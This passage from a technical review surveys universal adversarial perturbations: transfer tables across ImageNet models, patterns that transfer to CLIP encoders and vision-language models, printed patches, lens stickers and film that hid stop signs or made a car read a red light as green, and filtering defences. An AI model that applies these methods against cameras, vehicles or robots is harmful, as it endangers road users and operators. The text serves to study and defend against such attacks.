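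This view suggests that an attacker needs no images from the target's training set, because any varied photographs can serve as background. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted patterns using three unrelated photo collections and found them nearly as effective as patterns computed with ImageNet. The patterns computed with one collection, Pascal VOC, made VGG16 classify an average of 74.7% of test images as the chosen class. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds than photographs did.

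In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) made targeted universal perturbations for ten broad classes built from ImageNet categories. When magnified, the perturbations showed recognisable pieces of the target class, such as birds or dogs' heads. The pieces that looked most like the class were also the most effective when tested alone. The universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas perturbations made for single images fell to chance level (10%) when shifted by more than eight pixels.

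A second experiment tested how much of this carries over to real images. Park and colleagues labelled each training image with a random class and added a perturbation towards that class, so that only the perturbation predicted the label. A network trained on universal perturbations labelled 23.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 74.5% for a network trained on perturbations made for single images. Universal patterns contain some of the signal that networks use to classify real photographs, but much less than per-image perturbations do. The universal patterns also transferred less well to another ResNet-18 and to VGG16.

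The transfer results of Zhang and colleagues support this. Their "sea lion" pattern, computed on ResNet152, made that network classify 70.2% of images as sea lions, but the rate was at most 1.6% on four other networks. Between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, the rates were 13.7% in one direction and 44.5% in the other. The remaining pairs were all below 0.4%. The patterns still caused misclassification rates of 35% to 60% between unrelated networks. Those rates may include images the networks would have got wrong anyway, but they are far higher than the rates for the target class. The pattern acts as a "sea lion" feature for the network it was computed on, but on most other networks it only disrupts the prediction.

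The feature account therefore explains well why the pattern works on new images, but only partly why it works on other models. On this account, one remedy is to train on images that contain such features, drawn from every class, so that the network learns that the features do not predict the label. A detector could also look for the feature, since it is the same in every attacked image.

### How sparse patterns transfer between ImageNet models

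Kuvshinova and colleagues tested each of their nine sparse patterns on the eight other models. The table groups the fooling rates, in percent, by the model under attack. The averages are calculated from the published rates.

| Model under attack | Its own pattern | Lowest from another model | Highest from another model | Average from the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 94.6 | 76.0 (DeiT) | 98.3 (ViT) | 88.6 |
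| Wide ResNet101 | 94.4 | 71.5 (EfficientNetB3) | 96.6 (InceptionV3) | 88.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1 | 75.4 (DeiT) | 93.9 (InceptionV3) | 82.7 |
| ResNet152 | 94.8 | 66.0 (EfficientNetB3) | 97.2 (ViT) | 80.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 85.0 | 41.0 (EfficientNetB3) | 63.7 (ViT) | 53.8 |
| ViT | 52.5 | 17.3 (DenseNet161) | 58.3 (InceptionV3) | 29.8 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1 | 15.3 (DenseNet161) | 40.6 (DeiT) | 24.9 |
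| DeiT | 43.4 | 16.7 (DenseNet161) | 32.8 (ViT) | 23.0 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2 | 8.6 (Wide ResNet101) | 14.7 (InceptionV3) | 10.3 |

The share of labels a pattern changes depends far more on the model under attack than on the model that supplied the pattern. The average share ranges from 10% to 89% across target models, but only from 45% to 66% across source models. For example, the pattern from InceptionV3 changed 98.0% of the labels on ResNet101 and 14.7% on EfficientNetB3.

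In six of the nine cases, at least one sparse pattern computed on another model also did better than the model's own. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested dense patterns in 2016, however, each of the six networks was most vulnerable to the pattern computed on it. Transfer rates between networks were 39% to 74%, so the dense patterns exploited something the networks share, but they were also clearly fitted to the network they were computed on. The sparse patterns show much less sign of such fitting.

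The low figures for EfficientNetB3 are partly a result of the test design. This model takes images of 300×300 pixels, and seven of the eight borrowed patterns were made for 224×224. Kuvshinova and colleagues surrounded the smaller patterns with zeros, which leaves a wide border untouched and lowers the share of changed pixels from 5% to about 2.8%. InceptionV3 takes images of 299×299 pixels, so its pattern needed almost no padding. That pattern was also the most successful of the eight, and it worked nearly as often as EfficientNetB3's own. EfficientNetB3 does appear to resist these patterns, but the other seven figures overstate its resistance.

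Dense patterns from the same study, limited to 10/255, mostly transferred badly. The one from EfficientNetB3 fooled the other models on only 9% to 14% of images, about as often as random noise of similar size fooled older networks. But the dense patterns from DenseNet161 and ResNet152 changed InceptionV3's label on 90.1% and 88.1% of images, while InceptionV3's own dense pattern did so on only 27.9%. No other dense transfer rate exceeded 36%. The preprint doesn't explain these two exceptions, so they need checking before anyone relies on them.

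### How much is ordinary sensitivity to noise

The noise-like pattern fitted on EfficientNetB3 fools that model on only 15.2% of images, but it fools DenseNet161 on 75.8% and ResNet101 on 76.7%. A simple explanation is that the search on EfficientNetB3 produced more or less random dots, and that random dots are enough to fool DenseNet161 and ResNet101 on most images.

There is good reason to take noise seriously as a cause. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show how errors in random noise and errors under attack are connected. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value causes errors at a rate μ, then the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

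d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away. An error rate of just 1% in noise therefore implies that an attacker can find an error more than 20 times closer than the noise itself.

Real boundaries are curved, but Ford and colleagues found that most of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test points lay close to the predicted relation. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula is only a rough guide.

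These results concern a separate perturbation for each image, so they don't explain why a single pattern works on most images. For small dense patterns, the 2016 comparison with random perturbations rules out noise as the main cause.

Sparse patterns are much larger, though. Only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length points towards the boundary, where d is now the number of values in the image, so crossing a boundary at distance r takes a length of roughly r√d. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, on the 0–255 scale, and their universal pattern had a length of 2,000. Changing 5% of the pixels by the full range gives a length of up to 22,000, or about 13,000 after clipping if the original pixel values are spread evenly. A random pattern of this size should change far more than 10% of labels, at least on networks like those tested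 in 2016. At 135 changed pixels, where the sparse attack on ResNet152 matches the dense one, the length is at most about 5,100, so noise is a less likely explanation.

Still, the results for EfficientNetB3 don't prove that noise is the cause. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the class-wise patterns computed on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 33.8% of images and VGG-16 on 48.1%. Those perturbations were small, and random ones fooled the networks on at most about 10% of images. A pattern can work better on another model than on the one used to compute it even when noise has little effect, perhaps because the other model is more sensitive to the same directions. EfficientNetB3 and DenseNet161 could likewise share early-layer weaknesses that later layers of EfficientNetB3 correct.

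More recent evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) improves a population of patterns by repeated selection and random change, starting with patterns that are mostly zeros with random values elsewhere. In the illustrated run, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the sixty-fourth, so a random pattern can do nearly as much harm as an evolved one if it is strong enough.

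But the perturbation shrank during the run, so the search made some progress. The image batches also changed during the run, and the three networks in the study mislabel 19% to 30% of unaltered images. A difference of three percentage points would be about two images in a batch of 64.

If noise sensitivity explains much of the effect, the first remedy is to train on images with random noise, which takes little extra computation because it requires no attack. Ford and colleagues found that such training increased both tolerance of noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial error. Adversarial training also improved both, with a larger effect on the distance. A model trained on noise could still have weaknesses that only an optimised pattern exposes.

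### The control experiment that would separate the causes

The sparse-attack preprint does not compare its fitted patterns with an equal number of random pixels changed by the same amount, in either the main text or the appendix. Without that comparison, a fooling rate of 95% could mean that the search found a serious shared weakness, or that random dots would have fooled 80% of images anyway. The earlier comparison of DEceit's patterns with randomly placed pixels is the closest test, but those pixels still had optimised colours and the total change was far smaller.

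Among everyday kinds of image noise, the sparse pattern is closest to salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. ImageNet-C, a public test set of ImageNet photographs degraded by noise, blur and other faults, includes a coloured version called impulse noise. Ford and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose defences also report results on this test set. Kuvshinova and colleagues don't report the nine models' accuracy under impulse noise, which would give a rough estimate of the harm that unoptimised dots do. The estimate would be rough because ImageNet-C picks new pixels for each image and doesn't match the pattern's exact number of changes.

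A proper control would use the same models, images, clipping and number of changed pixels, and would compare the fitted pattern with several alternatives:

- Fixed random dots, with random positions and random extreme colours, averaged over many draws. The difference between this rate and the fitted pattern's rate is what the search contributes.
- Evenly spaced dots with random colours, because the even spacing of most fitted patterns might be enough to make dots more disruptive.
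- The fitted positions with shuffled colours, which would show whether position or colour matters.
- New random dots for every image, which would show whether it makes any difference that the pattern stays fixed.

Researchers should run the comparison at several pixel counts, including the small ones at which the sparse attack only matches the dense one. If random dots on 5% of pixels fool DenseNet161 on about 75% of images, the success of the EfficientNetB3 pattern is no evidence of shared structure, and the first priority would be to make models more tolerant of noise. If random dots fool it on only 20%, the pattern must exploit something the two models have in common, and training on noise would be a weak defence. The experiment needs no gradients or search, so it would take very little compute compared with the original study.

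### Transfer to newer encoders and vision-language models

Many newer vision systems are built on CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images from the web. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching images and captions close together. Such a system can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's list with the lists for the class names, which is called zero-shot classification. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often use a CLIP image encoder.

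In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal patterns that transfer to these systems. Their method searches for one dense pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 12/255 and moves the encoder's output for each image as far as possible from the original. The largest version draws on 64 public encoders. At each step it picks 16 of them, favouring those that the current pattern fools least and those it has seldom picked.

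The pattern was tested on nine other CLIP encoders and eight image collections. Success is the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The average success in zero-shot classification was 75.6%, ranging from 57.1% on STL-10 to 97.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it was 63.4%.

Using more surrogate encoders raised the average from 48.4% with one to 69.2% with 16 and 73.6% with 32. The limit on the perturbation stayed the same, so sensitivity to noise can't explain the gain. A pattern trained to fool many different encoders evidently exploits weaknesses that most of them share.

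Older patterns made for ordinary image classifiers also worked on CLIP encoders. The best, computed on an ensemble of classifiers, reached 50.8%, about the same as the best earlier patterns designed for CLIP. Transfer also depended on architecture. Patterns from convolutional CLIP encoders did poorly against transformer-based ones, but patterns from transformers worked on convolutional encoders. The sparse results for ImageNet models show a similar imbalance, with 98.3% from ViT to ResNet101 and 23.1% from ResNet101 to ViT.

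The patterns' appearance partly supports the feature account. Many look like buildings mixed with fragments of text, and encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produce patterns that resemble those images. Yet the encoders associate the building-like patterns with unrelated things, such as cheese. Huang and colleagues also found that the choice of images used to compute a pattern had little effect on how well it transferred. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that photographs serve mainly as background.

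The effect on complete vision-language models was weaker and less consistent. The table shows the relative performance loss, in percent, on image captioning and two sets of questions about images.

| Model | Captions (MSCOCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 64.1 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

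None of the four models used an encoder from the attackers' pool, so this is black-box transfer. But they are small, open models from around 2023, and their results can't be extrapolated to the much larger commercial systems of 2026. The tests show that universal perturbations still transfer between modern encoders, but they used dense, faint patterns, so they don't show how well those encoders withstand a fixed set of saturated dots on 5% of the pixels.

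## What an attacker can achieve against cameras and deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, the attacker adds a pattern to an image file, and the classifier receives exactly the pixel values he chose. He can do the same to a deployed system if he supplies the file, for instance by uploading it, or if he breaks into the link between the camera and the computer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists one attack on this link, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Any other attacker has to change something in front of the camera. The pattern then has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, viewing angle, lighting, resizing and compression.

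### From the printer to the model

A scattered pattern covers the whole image, so to reproduce it physically, an attacker would have to place its dots in front of everything the camera records. The attacker can only print the dots on one object in the scene or on a film over the lens.

Printing changes the pattern because office printers can't reproduce every colour that a file can hold, and the saturated colours of the dots in Kuvshinova and colleagues' pattern are among the hardest to print. Lighting changes the colours again, since a dot that looks bright red at noon may look brown in the shade.

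Changes in distance and angle weaken the attack more, because each dot was computed for one particular pixel. Suppose a dot covers exactly one pixel of the model's input and turns it from black to white. If the camera moves slightly, so that the dot straddles four pixels equally, each changes by only a quarter of the range. A plain white patch of 50×50 pixels, shifted the same way, still changes 49×49 pixels by the full amount, or 96% of its area.

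Resizing also weakens single-pixel changes. When software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by averaging, each 4×4 block becomes one pixel, and a single changed pixel keeps a sixteenth of its effect. A patch gets smaller too, but its interior keeps its colour. JPEG compression works on 8×8 blocks and stores fine detail less precisely than broad areas of colour, so it can weaken an isolated dot, which is mostly fine detail. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so a dot's colour blends with its neighbours'.

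In slides for a 2024 talk, Hammel shows an altered picture of a 50 speed-limit sign. The model labels the raw file "stop" but labels a smartphone photo of the same picture "speed limit 50". He concludes that such attacks need an input that is correct to the last bit, and that larger stickers resist noise better.

Connected patches survive better because neighbouring pixels can share a colour, so averaging them changes little. But averaging still removes fine detail from a patch, and doubling the distance from the camera cuts the patch's area in the image to a quarter.

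### The adversarial patch of 2017

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, built changes of position, size and angle into the search itself. Their patch replaces part of the photograph. At each step, the search pastes the patch into a random training photograph at a random position, size and rotation, and then uses the gradient to raise the probability of the chosen class. The patch p is the one that maximizes

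E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here A(p, x, l, t) is photograph x with the patch transformed by t and pasted at location l, ŷ is the chosen class, and E is the average over photographs, locations and transformations. A detail that works only at one size or position adds little to this average, so the search tends to find shapes and colours that work under many conditions.

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks to compute patches designed to make a classifier output "toaster", and tested each patch size on 400 photographs, at random positions. For a black-box test, they fitted the patch on four networks and tried it on the fifth. The patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, but they succeeded reliably only when they covered much more of the image than a perturbation made for a single photograph does.

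Those tests were digital, but Brown and colleagues also ran a physical one. They printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the five networks used to compute the patch. On a phone app they had not used to compute it, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They also advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright. The paper gives no success rate over many physical photographs, so the banana test shows the attack is possible but not how often it works.

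Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give a single label to a scene with several objects, and the patch only has to be the most prominent of them. A detector labels each object separately, so they expect it to report a toaster on the table and still find the banana. Many driving systems use detectors, so the result for classifiers doesn't directly apply to them.

### Stickers on the lens

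Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, made the attack universal by putting the pattern on the camera lens, where it affects every picture. They found that the optics rule out single-pixel dots, because a small opaque dot on the lens is out of focus and appears in the image as a large translucent blur. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the blur fainter but no smaller. In their setup, a printed dot with a radius of 0.025 inches (0.6 mm) produced a blur with a radius of about 40 pixels, which covers roughly 10% of a 224×224 image. Six dots can therefore affect more than half the pixels, each of them weakly, so the attack is hardly sparse.

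Li and colleagues first photographed 50 printed dots to learn what the camera would record. They then limited the search to each dot's position and a choice of ten printable colours. This restriction weakened the attack. A digital pattern made without it caused the network ResNet-50 to label 83% of street-sign images "projector", while digital versions of the six-dot stickers produced the chosen label on 33% of these images, averaged over 50 target classes.

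The physical test used printed dots stuck on a real camera lens and videos of 1,000 frames, which showed objects from different angles and distances. The attack on ResNet-50 was white-box.

| Object filmed | Correct label | Chosen wrong label | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 27.1% | 54.8% (mouse) | 18.1% |
| Keyboard | 32.0% | 52.2% (space bar) | 15.8% |
| Street sign | 19.4% | 60.5% (guitar pick) | 20.1% |
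| Street sign | 22.2% | 52.5% (envelope) | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | 33.0% | 42.7% (candle) | 24.3% |

The paper reports no results for the same videos without a sticker, and ResNet-50 mislabels 36% of ordinary street-sign images, so some of the other wrong labels may be mistakes the network would have made anyway. The attacker's chosen labels are better evidence that the stickers work, since the network labeled 0% of unaltered street signs "guitar pick". Each sticker was made for one kind of object, so it is universal only within that class.

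Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, made a similar film to hide stop signs from the detector YOLOv5, again with access to its weights. In a laboratory test with a camera pointed at a screen, the printed film reduced the detector's average precision for stop signs by 42.27% (average precision reflects both missed signs and false alarms). Detection of the other classes stayed at nearly 80%. A later black-box attack, *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), used only pink, blue and green film in its physical tests.

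Zolfi and colleagues also covered the front camera of a Tesla Model X with plain coloured film. Red film hid a stop sign from the driver-assistance system, and cyan film made the system show a red traffic light as green. An attacker who can reach the lens may therefore not need to compute an optimised pattern, unless he wants to cause one particular error or leave other objects unaffected.

### Tests on commercial cars

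An attacker usually can't obtain the model inside a car, and the car processes many frames of a sign before it reacts. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, made without access to the system's model, consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. A result from one system doesn't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that hide a sign from the detector. They computed each sticker on two public detectors, without access to the cars' software, and put it on a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Each sticker is made for one kind of sign but has to work in every frame as the car approaches.

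Two of the cars displayed stop signs and three displayed speed limits, which gave five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations in all. Wang and colleagues drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
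|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack that did best in the laboratory failed on every car. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the original papers counted frames or short stretches of road, while the car tests counted whole approaches. But a driver depends on the whole approach, so the lower rate is more relevant.

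Both successes were against the stop sign on the same car, where two of the six stickers tried worked on all three runs. An attacker who rents that model can try all six and keep the two that work, so the average over four cars understates the risk to its owners. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

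Wang and colleagues also looked into why so many attacks failed, and found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still displayed it correctly as they passed the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but needs to succeed only once to make the car display a sign that isn't there.

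If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently, then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of showing a false one = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the first is about 3% and the second about 97%. A measure that averages over frames gives 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied their version of this calculation to white-box attacks on public detectors, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2 and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB.

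The formulas assume that frames are independent, but an attack that works in one frame probably works in the next. Hiding a sign is therefore easier, and faking one harder, than the formulas imply. Memory also can't fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers and the car that two stickers fooled has it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and say the cause of that car's vulnerability is still unknown.

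By the same calculation, SIB's false signs would succeed in 64.2% of cases on detectors the attacker couldn't access, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the four cars, so they have no product results for the attack with the higher calculated success rate.

### Driving models and robots

Newer research systems for driving use vision-language models to describe the scene in camera images and recommend an action in words. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) used a black-box attack against three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They ran all their tests in the CARLA driving simulator.

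In one scene, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to produce answers such as "accelerate" instead of "brake". In the other, a patch on a billboard is meant to steer a car travelling at 85 km/h towards a barrier. The search for a patch tries 20 random changes at each step, each in both directions, and uses the models' answers to estimate which way to change the patch.

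Each patch produced the intended kind of answer in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames on the model it was made for, and in 64.7% to 79.4% on the other two. Fernandez and colleagues also report transfer rates of 73% to 91%, which give the success rate on another model as a percentage of the rate on the original model. Patches transferred better between the two models they group as CLIP-based, in line with the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues found across CLIP encoders.

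The results show that a patch can influence these models for most of an approach, which matters for safety designs that assume errors are short-lived. They don't show that a printed poster would do the same on a street. At the decisive moment, the bus-shelter patch fills 5% to 7% of the width of a 1,920-pixel image, or about 96 to 134 pixels. The patch is 512 pixels wide, so each camera pixel covers four or five of its columns, even before any loss of detail from a real printer, lens or weather.

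Robot control models turn images and instructions directly into movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these models, Pi0 and RDT, with a small sphere covered in a computed texture. The sphere is placed in the robot's workspace and is meant to disrupt whatever task the robot performs. They searched for the texture without using the models' weights, but they needed copies of the models and a simulator to run them in. The search rewarded textures that made the arm stray from its normal path, fail the task or change direction abruptly. It took about a week on a high-end graphics processor.

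In simulation, the sphere lowered the average success rate over 13 tasks by 31.2% to 39.9%. In a harder setting with random lighting and clutter, the success rate dropped to about 2%. Yang and colleagues also tried the sphere on a real two-armed robot and report a simulation-to-reality transfer rate of 81.4% to 82.2%. Their algorithm's baseline is a workspace without the sphere, so some of the loss could come from adding any unfamiliar object, whatever its texture. The real-robot test makes the evidence stronger than simulation alone would, but the test used research models, not a robot in commercial use.

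Published tests of physical black-box attacks are still rare. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey tabulates 29 attacks on visual perception, 20 of which assume white-box access. Only six are both physical and black-box, and the survey lists real-world test data for just one of those six.

### How universality lowers the cost

An attacker who wants a separate perturbation for each frame of a live camera has to obtain the frame, compute the perturbation and insert it before the model processes the frame. At 20 frames per second, a common rate for car cameras according to Wang and colleagues, that leaves 50 milliseconds. An attacker using a universal perturbation has no such deadline and doesn't need the live image.

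An attacker needs to compute a universal pattern only once. If computing the pattern takes time C and applying it takes time c, the average time per use over n uses is C/n + c. Spread over 1,000 uses, the roughly 85 hours that Kuvshinova and colleagues needed per model come to about five minutes per use. Other people can also apply the pattern without computing it themselves. Brown and colleagues point out that someone could make a patch offline and share it on the internet for others to print.

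The other cost, c, doesn't shrink with the number of uses. Someone has to put up each sticker and may be seen doing it. A lens film requires access to the camera itself, which Zolfi and colleagues suggest an attacker might get through the supply chain. A universal attack also saves less work for an attacker who uploads files, because he has every image and can attack each one separately.

### Whether real attackers would bother

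Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals choose the cheapest method that works, which is rarely an optimised perturbation. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a working phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these differed from anything in its training data, and in a smaller sample the researchers found evasion tricks that had been known for decades. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a phishing case of this kind and counts 23 uses of blurred logos and 20 of cropped ones. These pages are relevant to image classifiers because the criminals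 altered pictures by hand to get past a model that compares logos by appearance.

Apruzzese and colleagues give two more reasons for doubt. The first layers of Facebook's spam detection are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the result is delayed, which makes it a poor guide for an attacker's search. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with few queries, the first-placed team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

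More recent work on other kinds of systems makes the same argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of its objections is that academics performed some of these attacks without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to carry them out.

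Attackers have easier ways to interfere with road signs than optimised stickers. They can cover or remove a stop sign so that cars miss it, or put up an ordinary speed-limit sign so that cars read a false limit. An optimised sticker is worth the effort only if the attacker needs people to keep seeing a normal sign.

The evidence on the other side concerns what attackers could do. Stickers designed using public detectors hid a stop sign from a current car on every run, and printed signs had fooled another system years earlier. Even if real attackers never compute gradients, they might still use optimised patterns, because they can optimise a pattern without gradients. Croce and colleagues' random search did better than gradient-based attacks on ordinary networks, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could replace the gradient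 step in its attack with random choices. One skilled person can also compute a universal pattern for many unskilled users, so most criminals' lack of skill protects less against universal patterns than against attacks that need a new search each time.

Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They did their database search no later than February 2023, and such a database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Li and colleagues say most people would mistake their lens sticker for dust, so a victim might well blame the resulting errors on a dirty camera.

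Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars, lenses and robots described here. None of these works documents a criminal using a universal perturbation or an optimised patch against a deployed camera system. The known malicious cases involve simple manual changes to images, and deployed vision systems today are more likely to face those than a computed pattern. But the tests on cars show that an attacker with a reason to use a computed pattern would sometimes succeed.

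## Filtering, detection and limits on the input

An operator can defend a deployed classifier without changing its weights by cleaning each image before the classifier receives it, limiting the values inside the network, or having a second program reject suspicious images. Several of these defences work well against patterns that an attacker computed without knowing about them. None of the experiments described below tested them against an adaptive attacker using a sparse universal pattern.

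### A median filter on nine pixels

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. Take a 3×3 window of grey values in which an attacker has turned the centre pixel white:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Middle | 53 | 255 | 56 |
| Bottom | 54 | 57 | 58 |

The values in order of size are 52, 53, 54, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58 and 255. The fifth of the nine is 55, so the filter turns the white pixel back into an ordinary grey one. An averaging filter would give 77 and leave a visible smudge.

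The attacker has to turn at least five of the nine pixels white to make the median filter output 255. If only four are white, the median is the largest of the five unchanged values, which is at most 58. The five pixels must all change in the same direction, because with three white and two black, the median is still one of the unchanged grey values.

Scattered dots rarely fill more than half of a median filter's window, which they must do to get through. If an attacker alters 5% of pixels at random, the chance that a 3×3 window contains five or more of them is about 1 in 30,000, or fewer than two windows on average in a 224×224 image. Larger shapes survive much better. A solid 4×4 block loses only its four corner pixels to a 3×3 filter, and removing it completely takes a 7×7 window. Removing a 50×50 patch takes a 71×71 window, almost a third of the image's width, and a filter that large would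 also destroy the detail in the photograph.

### The filter test on the sparse attack

Kuvshinova and colleagues applied median filters of five sizes to their attacked images. The table also includes the unfiltered fooling rates, in percent, from their main experiment.

| Model | No filter | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 11×11 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 24.1 | 41.7 | 59.3 |
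| EfficientNetB0 | 37.1 | 17.3 | 29.3 | 41.0 | 67.0 | 82.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 89.1 | 95.3 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 79.7 | 88.3 |

They conclude that filtering makes the attack harder but doesn't fully protect the model. The EfficientNet results support this for small windows, but the DenseNet161 results don't, because that model's fooling rate rises with the three smallest filters and never falls below 79.7%.

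Blurring accounts for some of the label changes in the table. The fooling rate counts every changed label, and blurring a photograph can change its label without any attack. Kuvshinova and colleagues attribute the high rates at large windows to over-blurring, but they don't report how many labels the filter changes on unattacked images. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the 9.1% for EfficientNetB3 comes entirely from blur or whether some of the attack survived the filter.

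Blur can hardly explain the 95.3% rate for DenseNet161, though. A 3×3 filter should erase nearly all of the single-pixel dots in its pattern, and EfficientNetB0's rate was only 17.3% with the same filter. Either much more of the pattern survived than the arithmetic predicts, or that row of the table contains a mistake. Someone should rerun the test before citing the result for or against filtering.

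The test also left out the models that the attack fooled most often. All three tested patterns consist of single pixels, but the best patterns for the ResNets use 4×4 blocks, which a 3×3 filter mostly leaves in place.

### What filtering costs, and an attacker who expects it

Other experiments with median filters had mixed results. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) reports that the filter undid many sparse attacks on InceptionV3 but also lowered accuracy on unattacked images. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested commercial image-recognition services and found that the filter stopped most salt-and-pepper attacks. It cut the success rate of an attack that starts from a large perturbation by only about 10%. One entrant in the *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reported that median filtering did not reduce clean accuracy, but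 that entry used adversarially trained models, so the loss of accuracy may depend on the classifier behind the filter.

*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports the missing clean accuracy for a range of filters, but it tests them only against faint, dense universal patterns. The table shows some of its results for the network GoogLeNet, in percent. The "2016 pattern" comes from the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the "2018 pattern" comes from the newer paper's method when given access to training images.

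| Treatment of the image | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, 2016 pattern | Fooling rate, 2018 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| Median filter | 51.8 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Bilateral filter | 60.3 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.5 | 42.6 | 61.4 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.2 | 31.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained correction network | 68.9 | 21.4 | 52.5 |

The median filter lowered GoogLeNet's clean accuracy by 18 percentage points, so it must have changed the predicted label of at least 18% of unattacked images. The bilateral filter did better on both counts. It averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, which smooths faint noise and keeps edges sharp. But a saturated dot has few neighbours of similar colour, so a bilateral filter would leave it mostly intact. A filter chosen for faint patterns may therefore be the wrong choice for sparse ones.

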